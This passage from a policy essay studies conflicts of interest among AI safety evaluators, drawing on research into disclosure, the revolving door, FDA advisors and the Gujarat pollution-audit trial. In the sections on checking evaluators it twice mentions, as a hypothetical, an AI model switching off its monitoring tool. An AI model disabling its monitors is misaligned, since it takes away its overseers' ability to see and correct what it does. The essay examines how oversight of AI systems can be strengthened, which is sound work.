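Cain and colleagues proposed two reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. One is *strategic exaggeration*, in which advisors expect people to discount the advice and raise the figure to compensate. An advisor who wants a guess of $20 and expects a $4 discount will suggest $24. The other is *moral licensing*, in which advisors feel less guilty about misleading people who have been warned. Strategic exaggeration requires an intention to mislead, but moral licensing can also affect advisors who normally try to be fair. Moral licensing is therefore the greater danger with AI evaluators. Evaluators who have published a full list of ties may feel they have met their duty to be impartial, and check the report less carefully for bias.

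The evidence for these mechanisms is mixed. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, tested both in further experiments and concluded that they can lead to more biased advice. Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, found no sign of either. The advisors in their experiment did not expect disclosure to change people's reactions much, and did not consider deception more acceptable after disclosing. Deceptive advice was equally common with and without disclosure.

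The finding that disclosure makes advice worse has held up better in a more realistic setting. In another of Cain's experiments, 261 people estimated the prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each estimator kept the same advisor throughout, so an advisor could lose the estimator's trust. Conflicted advisors still suggested an average of $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it.

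Sunita Sah repeated the house-price experiment in 2019 and again found that disclosure made the advice more biased. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists this repeat as successful in its entry *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. Sah has often worked with Cain and Loewenstein, so this wasn't a fully independent check. In the new experiment, she found little or no evidence that disclosure made estimators guess higher, guess less accurately or discount the advice more. When she pooled the old and new data, however, estimators earned less with disclosure.

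Disclosure has had better results in some laboratory experiments that added features of real life, such as feedback, sanctions and professional norms. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that these results carry over to medicine, because the experiments made it unrealistically clear that the advisor was lying on purpose. This is a good objection, but it also applies to the coin-jar experiment, where an advisor who privately thinks a jar holds $17 and writes down $24 knows that the advice is false. That experiment is therefore a better guide to deliberate favoritism than to an honest evaluator's self-serving reasoning.

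### Pressure to follow advice that people distrust

In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) studied what happens when the advisor is present for the decision. They recruited members of the public in Pittsburgh and paired each advisor with a *chooser*, who could roll one of two dice to win gift cards, snacks or drinks. Die A had better prizes, and 98% of people in an earlier test preferred it. But advisors with a conflict received a prize only if the chooser picked die B. Some had to write out a statement disclosing this, while others had to keep quiet about it. Choosers saw the full list of prizes and made their choice in front of the advisor.

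Disclosure raised the share of choosers who picked the worse die from 42% to 76%. Choosers whose advisors disclosed the conflict and recommended die B trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice, but felt more uncomfortable about rejecting the recommendation. Sah and colleagues call this the *panhandler effect*, in which disclosure feels like a request for a favor once both people know what the advisor wants. When the best prize was a $50 voucher instead of a $20 one, disclosure still raised the share picking the worse die, from 30% to 75%.

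*Insinuation Anxiety*, a later paper by the same researchers, identified a related pressure, the fear that rejecting the advice will look like an accusation of bias. The fear occurred with large and small conflicts, and whether or not the law required the disclosure. It was weaker when someone other than the advisor disclosed the conflict.

An outside source also helped in the die-roll experiments. When advisors disclosed the conflict themselves and recommended die B, 92% of choosers followed the advice. This fell to 72% when the experimenters disclosed it instead, and to 47% when the chooser also knew that the advisor was unaware of the disclosure. This experiment had no group without disclosure, so it can't show whether outside disclosure is better than none. In a similar comparison, 52% followed the advice after outside disclosure, about the same as the 53% who followed it without disclosure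 in the first experiment. Outside disclosure may therefore remove the harm without adding much protection.

Another experiment tested privacy. The table shows the share of choosers who picked the worse die after their advisor recommended it.

| When the chooser decided | Without disclosure | With disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| In front of the advisor | 28% | 88% |
| After a chance to reconsider alone | 28% | 50% |
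| Alone from the start | 15% | 59% |

Deciding in private reduced the pressure to follow bad advice but did not remove it. Of the choosers who took the bad advice after a disclosure, 43% changed their minds once the advisor had left. But people who decided alone from the start were still far more likely to take it if the advisor had disclosed the conflict.

The prizes were small, and people might resist the pressure more when a bad choice costs them thousands of dollars. Someone who reads an evaluator's report online also doesn't have to face its author. The pressure is more likely to affect an AI company's directors or a government official who meets the evaluator every week. They would do better to learn about the evaluator's ties from a public register, and to decide what to do about the report without the evaluator present.

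### When advisors can turn down the conflict

In all these experiments, the advisors could not avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisors choose whether to avoid it. The advisors helped other people guess how many of the 900 dots in a grid were filled. The advisors knew the answer, but the people they advised saw only nine of the dots.

In a first experiment, the advisors couldn't avoid the conflict, and disclosure again made the advice worse. Advisors overstated the number by 29 dots on average without disclosure and by 92 with it. The people they advised reported less trust after a disclosure, but their guesses were 100 dots too high on average, so overall they did not discount the advice. They had little other information, since nine dots gave them only a very rough idea of the total.

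In the next experiment, advisors could decline the conflict. They could earn $5 if the guess was accurate, or accept a deal that paid $10 if the guess was at least 100 dots too high. The deal was accepted by 63% of advisors when it would stay secret and by 33% when they knew they would have to disclose it. With disclosure, the average overstatement fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of accurate guesses rose from 14% to 35%. Of the advisors who declined the deal, 74% gave an ethical reason.

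A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisors, had a similar result:

- 39% accepted the conflict when it would stay secret.
- 16% accepted it when they had to disclose it.
- 24% accepted it when they could choose whether to disclose it.

When disclosure was voluntary, all 65 advisors who had turned down the conflict told the other person so. Voluntary disclosure worked well here partly because people learned when an advisor had refused to disclose. Outside the laboratory, a reader may not notice that a report has no statement about ties.

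These are the most encouraging results for disclosure, and they don't depend on anyone's ability to correct for bias. However, the advisors were giving up only a few dollars, and they knew about the disclosure before they decided. An evaluator who knows they must publish any job discussions with an AI company might likewise avoid having them. But disclosure can't deter evaluators from depending on the company for access, because that dependence comes with the role.

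### Laws that publish payments to doctors

American laws on drug company payments test whether this deterrence also works when more money is involved. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) summarizes several studies of their effects. Guo and Sriram found that a disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions for both branded and generic antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, which lower cholesterol. If doctors had only stopped favoring the promoted brands, some of those patients would probably have received generics instead. Perhaps marketing had increased the use of these drugs in general.

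Another study in the same summary found that the federal law behind the meal records DeJong and colleagues used had little effect on average payments, but that companies shifted to paying larger sums to fewer doctors. Chen and colleagues found a similar split in states that required public posting of payments. Payments fell for doctors who accepted less than $100 and rose for those who accepted more. The embarrassment of appearing on a public list may deter doctors from accepting a free lunch but not a large consulting fee.

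Sah and Loewenstein had suggested that disclosure deters doctors more as the conflict grows, since a more tempting payment also does more damage to a doctor's reputation. The rise in larger payments is evidence against this. Sah and Loewenstein also point to a decline in drug marketing spending in Washington, D.C., from 2007 to 2010, after the city required companies to disclose it. But those years included a severe recession, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether doctors or companies made the change. *The Burden of Disclosure* cites an earlier study by Pham-Kanter and two colleagues, which suggested that payment disclosure laws were unlikely to have much effect on prescribing.

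Publishing payments therefore seems to discourage small ties more than large ones. This helps somewhat, since there is evidence that even cheap meals can influence doctors. But it would be a weak defense against the conflicts that matter most at an AI company, such as valuable shares or the prospect of a well-paid job.

### Showing reviewers the authors' conflicts

Medical journals require authors to disclose their conflicts so that other experts can take them into account when judging the research. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this works at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, a leading journal in its field. The trial covered 1,480 manuscripts submitted between 2014 and 2018 and 838 reviewers, who didn't know the authors' names. For each manuscript, the researchers randomly decided whether the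 first reviewer would see the authors' disclosures, then alternated between showing and withholding them for later reviewers. Reviewers with and without the information therefore judged the same papers.

Reviewers rated each manuscript from 1 to 5. Those who saw the disclosures gave an average score of 2.74, and those who did not gave 2.70, a difference of 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.14). For manuscripts whose authors had reported a conflict, the averages were 2.96 with disclosure and 2.85 without, a difference of 0.11 (−0.05 to 0.26). The intervals make it unlikely that disclosure lowered the average score by more than about 0.05 points. Disclosure also did not change any of the seven more specific ratings, such as the quality of the methods.

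Earlier studies asked doctors to rate the credibility of short, fictional research summaries, and most found that disclosing a conflict lowered the ratings. But the doctors knew they were in a study and may have given the ratings they thought were expected. In the *Annals* trial, the reviewers were making real recommendations about publication.

After submitting their reviews, the reviewers told the researchers that conflicts of interest were important and that they could correct for those that authors disclosed. Yet they didn't think being in the other group would have changed their scores. The scores they said they would have given there averaged 2.67, compared with 2.69 for their actual scores.

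Loewenstein told Carnegie Mellon University that the trial was further evidence that disclosure hadn't dealt with the problem. That is a fair conclusion about the scores, but the trial doesn't show whether they should have changed. A reviewer who examined a conflicted paper more closely and found nothing wrong would have had no reason to mark it down, and the trial didn't measure whether the conflicted papers were biased. Still, reviewers had no clear way to adjust a score based on a list of grants and fees, because the list didn't identify any particular weakness in the research.

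### Which readers can use a disclosure

A disclosure is most useful to someone who has the time and ability to check the evidence. Such a reader doesn't need to guess how many points or dollars to take off, and can instead look harder at the judgments the tie might have affected. If an evaluator with ties to an AI company decides that a model switched off its monitoring tool by accident, a second evaluator with the same logs can test that explanation. But the reviewers at the *Annals* had both the manuscripts and the expertise, so being able to check doesn't guarantee that a disclosure will change a judgment. It would help to assign someone to recheck the conclusions that favor the company.

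Readers who must take the judgment on trust are more like the people who saw nine dots out of 900. They know that the advice may be wrong but not by how much, so they can easily discount it too little or reject a sound report. Disclosure may even make them trust the advice more. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018) found in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* that readers could take a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise, though less so when they thought about it carefully. A statement that an evaluator has worked closely with a company for years could have the same effect.

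Disclosure can still help these readers if they can easily switch to an advisor without the tie, as a patient sometimes can by getting a second opinion. But the public can't commission another report on an AI model when the company controls access to the evidence. For most people, then, the main benefit of disclosure is that it might discourage the evaluator from accepting avoidable ties.

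## Payments and jobs that come after the decision

An advisor can't disclose a tie that doesn't exist yet. If a drug company first pays an expert a year after a favorable vote, the expert had nothing to report when voting, even if the hope of being paid influenced the vote.

Most conflict rules cover the present and the recent past. BioSpace's *Investigation Examines Big Pharma Payments to FDA Advisers* reports that FDA committee members must also name any "prospective employer", but need not report payments they merely expect. A member who has not discussed money with anyone can truthfully report no ties even if they believe that companies prefer to hire friendly experts.

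That belief can be worth as much as a fee. Suppose a specialist thinks that voting yes would raise the chance of getting $100,000 of consulting work from 10% to 15%. On average, the yes vote is then worth:

0.05 × $100,000 = $5,000

Votes are public, so a company can reward a specialist with paid work afterward without having promised it. Recusal helps little, because almost any specialist in the field could hope for such work.

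### What FDA advisors received after voting

In 2018 the journalists Charles Piller and Jia You published an investigation of such payments in the magazine *Science*. They traced 107 physicians who had served on committees that reviewed 28 drugs between 2008 and 2014, all of which the FDA went on to approve. Gizmodo's *Doctors Who Recommend Drugs for Approval Often Get Big Pharma Money After* describes how they searched for these physicians in Open Payments, the federal database of drug company payments, for the years 2013 to 2016. They counted money from the makers of the drugs that each physician had reviewed and from those makers' competitors:

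- 40 physicians (37%) received more than $10,000.
- 26 of those (24% of the total) received more than $100,000.
- 7 (7%) received $1 million or more.

The 17 highest earners received more than $26 million, or about $1.5 million each, and 94% of it came from the makers of drugs they had reviewed or from competitors. These figures include research funding paid to a physician's institution, which the physician can't spend personally but which can still build their career.

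BioSpace gives the example of Brilinta, AstraZeneca's anti-clotting drug. No member of the committee that reviewed it disclosed a conflict, but after the drug went on sale, AstraZeneca paid four members for travel and advice.

Some of the payments continued existing relationships. According to MDedge's *Conflicts of interest among FDA advisers*, 11 of the 17 highest earners had received support from competitors during their committee service or in the year before it, and five had received support from the maker of a drug they reviewed. The FDA neither disclosed these ties nor issued waivers for them. The journalists couldn't find out whether the agency had decided the ties weren't conflicts or hadn't known about them, because it refused to release members' disclosure forms or explain how it checks them.

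The investigation doesn't establish that companies were rewarding advisors for their help, although Axios (2018) reported that advisors were "getting rewarded later" by the companies they had helped. Its totals don't compare members who voted yes with members who voted no, or committee members with equally prominent specialists who never served. Companies would probably have paid many of the 40 however they voted, and even if yes voters earned more, that could be a selection effect. But the totals probably miss some payments, because Open Payments began only in 2013 and some of the votes were in 2008.

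Gizmodo points out that a competitor can benefit when the first drug of a new type wins approval, because that clears the way for its own. The competitor may therefore have a reason to reward members who voted for approval. This weakens the FDA's earlier argument that members with ties to a competitor vote against their financial interest when they support a new drug.

The highest-paid physicians who replied to *Science* denied that the money reflected any bias, and many stressed the need for impartial reviews. The FDA did not comment on the findings, but it told Gizmodo that it had to deal with conflicts without needlessly excluding experts. Vinay Prasad, a cancer specialist at Oregon Health & Science University, told *Science* that advisors' careers gave them good reason to "play nice with these companies".

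### Drug reviewers who left for industry

The FDA's own medical reviewers, who assess drugs full time, can hope for a job in the drug industry as well as a consulting fee. In 2016 Prasad and Jeffrey Bien published a study in *The BMJ* of 55 reviewers who had worked on blood and cancer drugs between 2001 and 2010. KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma* reports that 26 of them left the agency and 15 of those 26 later worked or consulted for the industry (58% of those who left and 27% of the whole group).

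The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 55 people. If they were a random sample of reviewers, the true share moving to industry could be between about 17% and 40%. The estimate may also be too low, since The Hospitalist notes that Bien and Prasad couldn't identify later jobs for everyone.

Bien and Prasad acknowledged that the move from regulator to industry advisor "seems logical", according to Mezher (2016), in *FDA and the Public Interest*. They found no impropriety. Prasad told The Scientist's *Q&A* that he worried the prospect of such a job "may make you more likely to want to be agreeable". The FDA replied that it had many policies to guard against conflicts. The study can't settle the disagreement, because it counted job moves and did not examine whether the reviewers who moved had been more lenient.

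### Credit analysts and their future employers

Finance has better data on this question. Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the companies they grade sometimes hire the agencies' analysts. The ratings are public, so researchers can check how an analyst rated a company before joining it.

*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) looked for inflated ratings by comparing each rating with another agency's rating of the same company. Suppose two agencies give a company the same grade, and then the analyst at the first agency raises it by one grade while the second agency leaves its grade unchanged. If the company later hires that analyst, the one-grade gap is a sign of inflation, because both agencies should have raised their grades if the company's finances had really improved.

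The comparison showed that analysts gave inflated ratings to their future employers before changing jobs. The researchers found no evidence that the same analysts inflated their ratings of other companies, so a generally generous attitude can't explain the result. The inflated ratings also became less informative when checked against market measures of the company's credit quality. If analysts had rated a company highly and wanted to work there because they had learned something good about it, their ratings should have become more informative. This is stronger evidence of bias than the FDA voting studies because it compares the same person's judgments of different companies.

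Stock analysts behaved similarly. A 2014 study by Ben Lourie found that they became more optimistic about the companies that later hired them and more pessimistic about those companies' rivals, according to ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. An evaluator who works with several AI companies and hopes to join one could be biased in favor of that company and against the others.

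### When strictness helps a career

The hope of a job can also make people stricter. Regulators can show their expertise to employers who want it by building difficult cases and catching what others miss. Economists call this the human capital hypothesis. The opposing rent-seeking hypothesis predicts that regulators will go easy on future employers or spend their time making contacts.

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested both hypotheses on lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. They followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The researchers measured strictness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution,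 and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive.

In cases with damages, lawyers who later joined law firms won larger amounts than their colleagues did. There was no overall difference in the likelihood of criminal proceedings or of charges against the chief executive. Lawyers who joined firms that specialized in defending clients against the SEC were stricter on all three measures. Compared with joining a firm at the middle of the range of specialization, joining one at the 75th percentile was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% rise in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% rise in the likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

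Some measures, however, showed weaker enforcement by lawyers based in Washington and by those who joined firms with many former SEC staff, where contacts may matter more than courtroom skill. The study also covers only cases the SEC brought, so it would leave out any in which a lawyer pleased a future employer by persuading colleagues not to file charges. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on the SEC inconclusive. They think several layers of review make it hard for individual staff to do favors, and they see more danger in the influence of the senior people who set the agency's priorities.

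Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, found evidence for both hypotheses among the same 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's. The study covers their 24,406 ratings of securities backed by pools of loans, issued between 2000 and 2009. A separate team at Moody's later corrected the ratings, and Kempf treated large corrections as a sign that the original analyst had been inaccurate. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products were 78% more likely to get a job at a leading investment bank that sold such securities.

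The banks might simply have hired the best analysts, so Kempf tested whether the same analysts became more or less accurate as their chances of being hired changed. One method used sudden changes in investment banks' hiring. The other used the departures of colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year but rated different securities. With both methods, better job prospects appeared to make analysts more accurate, by 38% to 44% for each standard deviation increase in the chance of being hired.

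However, analysts who were optimistic about a bank's deals were more likely to get a job at that bank, although general optimism didn't help them. ProMarket reports that analysts' ratings of a future employer's securities also became less accurate in their last year at Moody's. Kempf argues that the overall benefit can still be large, because almost every rating lets an analyst show skill, but only a few give the analyst a chance to please a future employer.

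This argument has a gap because Kempf compares analysts with colleagues at the same agency. If the hope of a bank job made all of them too lenient, the comparison would not show it. That is hard to rule out for the years before the financial crisis, which many critics blamed on inflated ratings.

Whether strictness helps a career also depends on whom it hurts. An SEC lawyer who wins heavy damages hurts the accused company, while the law firm that later hires the lawyer loses nothing and gains a skilled litigator. Most of a Moody's analyst's ratings had nothing to do with the analyst's future employer. An embedded evaluator, however, writes only about a company that might later hire them.

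AI companies need people who can find faults in their models, so an evaluator who uncovers a serious one may well get a job offer. But the evaluator can show that skill to the company's engineers in private and still soften the published report. The hope of a job may therefore lead an evaluator to search harder for problems but describe them less candidly to the public.

Moves from industry seem less worrying than moves into it. Neither deHaan and colleagues nor Kempf found much difference between people who had come from industry and their colleagues, although both groups were small. Former employees of AI companies may still feel loyal to them, but they don't need to impress a future employer unless they hope to return.

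### Cooling-off periods and other limits

A cooling-off period makes people wait before they take certain jobs or do certain work for a new employer. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, a one-year rule barred him from personally appearing before the agency for the firm's clients. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* pointed out that he could still take the job and give valuable advice behind the scenes. Such a rule limits the use of old contacts but does little about officials' hope of being hired.

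A ban on taking the job at all would do more, but a short ban would leave most of the reward in place. If an evaluator plans to spend the next five years in a job that pays $300,000 a year more, a one-year wait removes $300,000 of the extra $1.5 million. A longer wait would weaken the incentive further, but would also make it harder to recruit evaluators. None of the studies of analysts and SEC lawyers measured how a cooling-off period affects people's judgments, so the case for one rests on this reasoning and on the evidence that the bias exists.

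Kempf favors considering a narrow ban, which would bar analysts only from joining companies they had recently rated. At Moody's, 27% of analysts joined a leading investment bank, but only 13% joined one whose deals they had rated. A narrow ban would therefore have blocked at most about half of these moves and left analysts with a reason to do accurate work. An embedded evaluator under a similar rule could still join a rival of the AI company they had evaluated, and that rival might reward harsh findings.

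Requiring evaluators to report job talks sounds easier, since it would burden an honest evaluator very little and let someone else take over the work, but a similar rule in finance has a discouraging record. Stock analysts had to disclose in their research reports when they were seeking a job with a company they covered. In Hedge Fund Alpha's *The Revolving-Door of Sell-Side Analysts*, Lourie describes checking hundreds of reports by analysts who later moved to companies they had covered and finding no disclosures. Lourie also knew of no action by the industry's regulator against any of these analysts. An evaluator in job talks with the company under assessment would have the same reason to keep quiet, so a reporting rule should also bind the company, which knows whom it is interviewing.

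The move itself is much harder to hide. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 American financial reform, requires rating agencies to disclose when an analyst leaves for a company that the analyst had rated. An evaluation organization could do the same and have someone else recheck the departing evaluator's findings from the last year, the period in which Kempf found that analysts' accuracy declined. The recheck would come too late to stop a bad report from influencing a release, but evaluators would know while writing that such a move would lead to one.

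Banning later payments would address the problem *Science* found at the FDA. Piller told Gizmodo that the agency could ask advisors not to take money from companies they had evaluated, as several medical societies recommend. The cardiology associations already bar panel members from new relevant ties, but only until the guideline comes out, so a company can pay them the day after. A longer ban could drive away experts who rely on industry grants for their research. If all 40 physicians who later received more than $10,000 had refused to serve, the FDA would have lost more than a third of the group. A ban limited to personal fees from the drug's maker would exclude fewer people.

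Strict rules can also drive away people who already do the work. *Regulations and brain drain* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2019) linked departures by star Wall Street analysts to new rules on conflicts of interest, although those rules restricted pay rather than later jobs. deHaan and colleagues expect that stopping moves between the SEC and private firms would force the agency to pay more or accept weaker candidates. Matching law firms' salaries would also make private jobs less tempting. Doing the same for AI evaluators would require a source of money that is independent of AI companies and large enough to compete with their salaries.

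## Changing who pays: the trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

If a company's money can bias an evaluator, one remedy is for somebody else to pay. The medical studies can't show whether this works, because nobody assigned the experts' ties at random. The best evidence comes from a two-year trial with factories in Gujarat, in western India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The researchers randomly assigned factories either to keep choosing and paying their own pollution auditors or to lose that power. The two groups differed at the start only by chance, so a large difference in the auditors' honesty afterward is good evidence that the reform caused it.

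### Auditors whom the factories chose

In 1995 farmers took Gujarat's government to court for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, which funds research on development programs and supported the trial with pollution auditors. The court ordered highly polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visited the factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its smoke and wastewater, and sent a report to the factory and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor.

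The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of anyone who filed false reports. These rules achieved little while factories could switch to a more lenient auditor. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). The average price factories reported paying was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the trial, cost about 40,000. At such prices, many auditors probably skipped measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

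### The four parts of the reform

The trial included all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The old system continued at 240 of them. The other 233 got a reform with four parts:

1. *Random assignment.* The researchers drew an auditor for each factory by lot, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. *A fixed fee from a central pool.* Auditors received 45,000 rupees per factory whatever they reported. The money came from funds that the researchers had raised, and it covered the cost of the work plus a small profit.
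3. *Second checks.* Staff from engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same places in the factory, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
4. *Pay for accuracy.* In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per factory, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000.

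To measure accuracy, the researchers gave each auditor a score for each pollutant:

score = (auditor's reading − college's reading) / standard deviation of the colleges' readings

The researchers then averaged the scores across pollutants, so an auditor whose readings all matched the colleges' would score 0. Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced measurements at a sample of factories under the old system, which let the researchers compare the two groups.

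### Fewer false reports and less pollution

At factories under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of readings for particulate matter, the dust and soot in smoke, were over the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% were. Of the auditors' readings, 73% lay between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Auditors were apparently making up numbers that were low enough to pass but high enough to look plausible.

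The table covers all the pollutants. The figures for the reformed system follow from the researchers' regression estimates.

| | Within the limit according to auditors | Within the limit according to the colleges | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 |
| Reformed system | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 |

The reform therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance, but auditors still reported too many particulate readings just under the limit.

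Some audit firms worked under both the old and reformed systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit at reformed factories than at other factories. Their staff and reputation were the same in both places, so the difference must come from the terms on which they worked, rather than from honest auditors being keener to join the reformed system.

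About six months after the last audits, a survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories with reformed audits than at those under the old system. J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. Capping the highest readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the reduction in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

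The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the regulator was much more likely to punish extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. The worst polluters therefore had the most to fear from an honest report. Where nobody acts on bad findings, better auditing may make reports more accurate without improving safety.

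Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300. The benefit estimate depends on rough assumptions about the damage pollution does.

### Why external funding can't take all the credit

Every reformed factory got all the changes at once, and the trial was too small to test them separately. The central pool replaced the factory as payer, the factory lost its choice of auditor, the fee nearly doubled, and the second checks began. Any of these changes could have made auditors more honest.

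The researchers argue that the parts depend on one another. If a central pool pays but the factory still chooses, auditors known to be lenient will get more work. Random assignment stops this, but an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements will have to skip some. A generous fee covers them, but without second checks the auditor could keep the money, or take a bribe from the factory, and invent the readings. Second checks alone would leave lenient auditors with an advantage in finding clients.

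There is some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy had a separate effect. The pollution they reported at reformed factories had been falling during the first year, then rose by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the old system, when the bonuses began. The factories probably did not become dirtier so suddenly, so the most likely explanation is that auditors became more truthful. If so, a fixed fee from a neutral source had not removed all of the bias. But the researchers did not randomize the bonuses, and something else may have changed at the start of the year. There is also tentative evidence that auditors under the old system reported more accurately after the colleges had rechecked one of their clients.

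The trial therefore strongly supports the package as a whole but only weakly supports external funding alone. Changing who paid probably helped mainly because the factory could no longer withhold the fee or hire another auditor.

### What Gujarat adopted

In 2015, Gujarat's regulator began assigning auditors at random and fixing their fees across the state. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the factory nor an official can influence the choice. But J-PAL reports that the factories pay the fees themselves. This falls short of external funding, although a factory no longer controls how much its auditor earns.

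The regulator had also approved on-site second checks, but as of 2019 its officials were still reviewing the reports themselves instead of sending academics to re-measure. A former official told 3ie that only the "practicable" suggestions had gone ahead. 3ie suspects the reason was a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. The trial can't show how well this reduced version works, and the missing on-site checks may be among the most important parts.

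In August, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of auditors but leave fees to later guidelines. The rules are not entirely consistent, because they also list audits for which a company chooses its own auditor.

### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's auditors seem to have falsified readings deliberately, whereas an AI evaluator is more likely to slant a judgment without noticing. Both should have less motive to distort their findings if the company no longer controls the fee, but a second check catches an invented number much more easily than a generous interpretation.

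Random assignment also requires enough auditors to choose from. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the trial, and more auditors volunteered for the reformed system than it could use. In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues estimated in *Frontier AI Auditing* that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI, including those in government institutes. Apollo Research had about 15 to 20 staff. Evaluators also specialize, for example in deception or biological risks, so a lottery might have only one or two qualified entrants. They need time to learn a company's systems as well. For complex work of this kind, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year, which would suit embedded evaluators but give them longer to make friends at the company.

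A small number of reports also weakens random checks. Suppose that an auditor files false reports on ten factories, and each has a 20% chance of a second check. The chance that the checkers visit at least one of them is:

1 − 0.8^10 = 0.89

For an AI evaluator who writes two misleading reports a year, it is only:

1 − 0.8^2 = 0.36

To deter bias as strongly, checkers would have to re-examine most of the important AI reports.

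Second checks would also need a standard to compare reports against. A pollutant has a unit, a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, but frontier AI has no generally accepted, detailed audit criteria, as Brundage and colleagues point out. If two evaluators disagree about why a model switched off its monitoring tool, the second isn't necessarily right. Paying evaluators to agree would encourage them to guess what their colleagues will write. Second checks would work better on the parts of a report that others can reproduce, such as the result of a capability test or the number of incidents in a log.

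Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal for checking a monitor without a second opinion. The person who hires the monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. An oversight body could test evaluators this way by planting a known fault in a test model or a set of records. This would measure both skill and candor, provided that the evaluators couldn't tell planted faults from real ones.

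Access is a harder problem. The colleges' staff only had to reach a chimney or a drain, but a second AI evaluator may need the same version of the model, the same logs and enough computing power to repeat the tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a separate auditor with equivalent access could redo an audit. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) says that companies are reluctant to grant access even to the first auditor, and argues that more data or computing power can make some critical audits possible without that access. Extra data or computing power might help a second team test a public model, but not investigate an incident recorded only in the company's logs. AI systems can also change within days, so the company would have to preserve the evidence.

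India's national rules give government-assigned auditors the right to enter a site, take samples and obtain documents. AI evaluators mostly rely on contracts that companies sign voluntarily. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could put their future access at risk. A central pool would still leave evaluators dependent on companies for access, and only a legal right of entry or a similar guarantee could change that.

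Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, report that Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. In September 2026, California passed a law that creates a system for approving evaluators but does not require companies to use them. Compulsory audits won't be enough if companies choose the auditors, since Gujarat's audits were compulsory under the old system too.

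### Ways to pay for AI evaluation

Most of the money for outside AI evaluation now comes from philanthropy and from the companies themselves. Company fees are the easiest to arrange, and they make the business that creates the risk pay for checking it. Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards for auditors who take them:

- The fee doesn't depend on the findings, and no single client supplies a large part of the auditor's revenue.
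- Audit firms keep consulting strictly separate from auditing.
- Lead auditors hold no shares directly in the company they audit, and other team members disclose any they hold.
- People who move between an auditor and an AI company, in either direction, observe a cooling-off period.
- Contracts follow standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for lenient ones.
- A public register lists auditors' ties.

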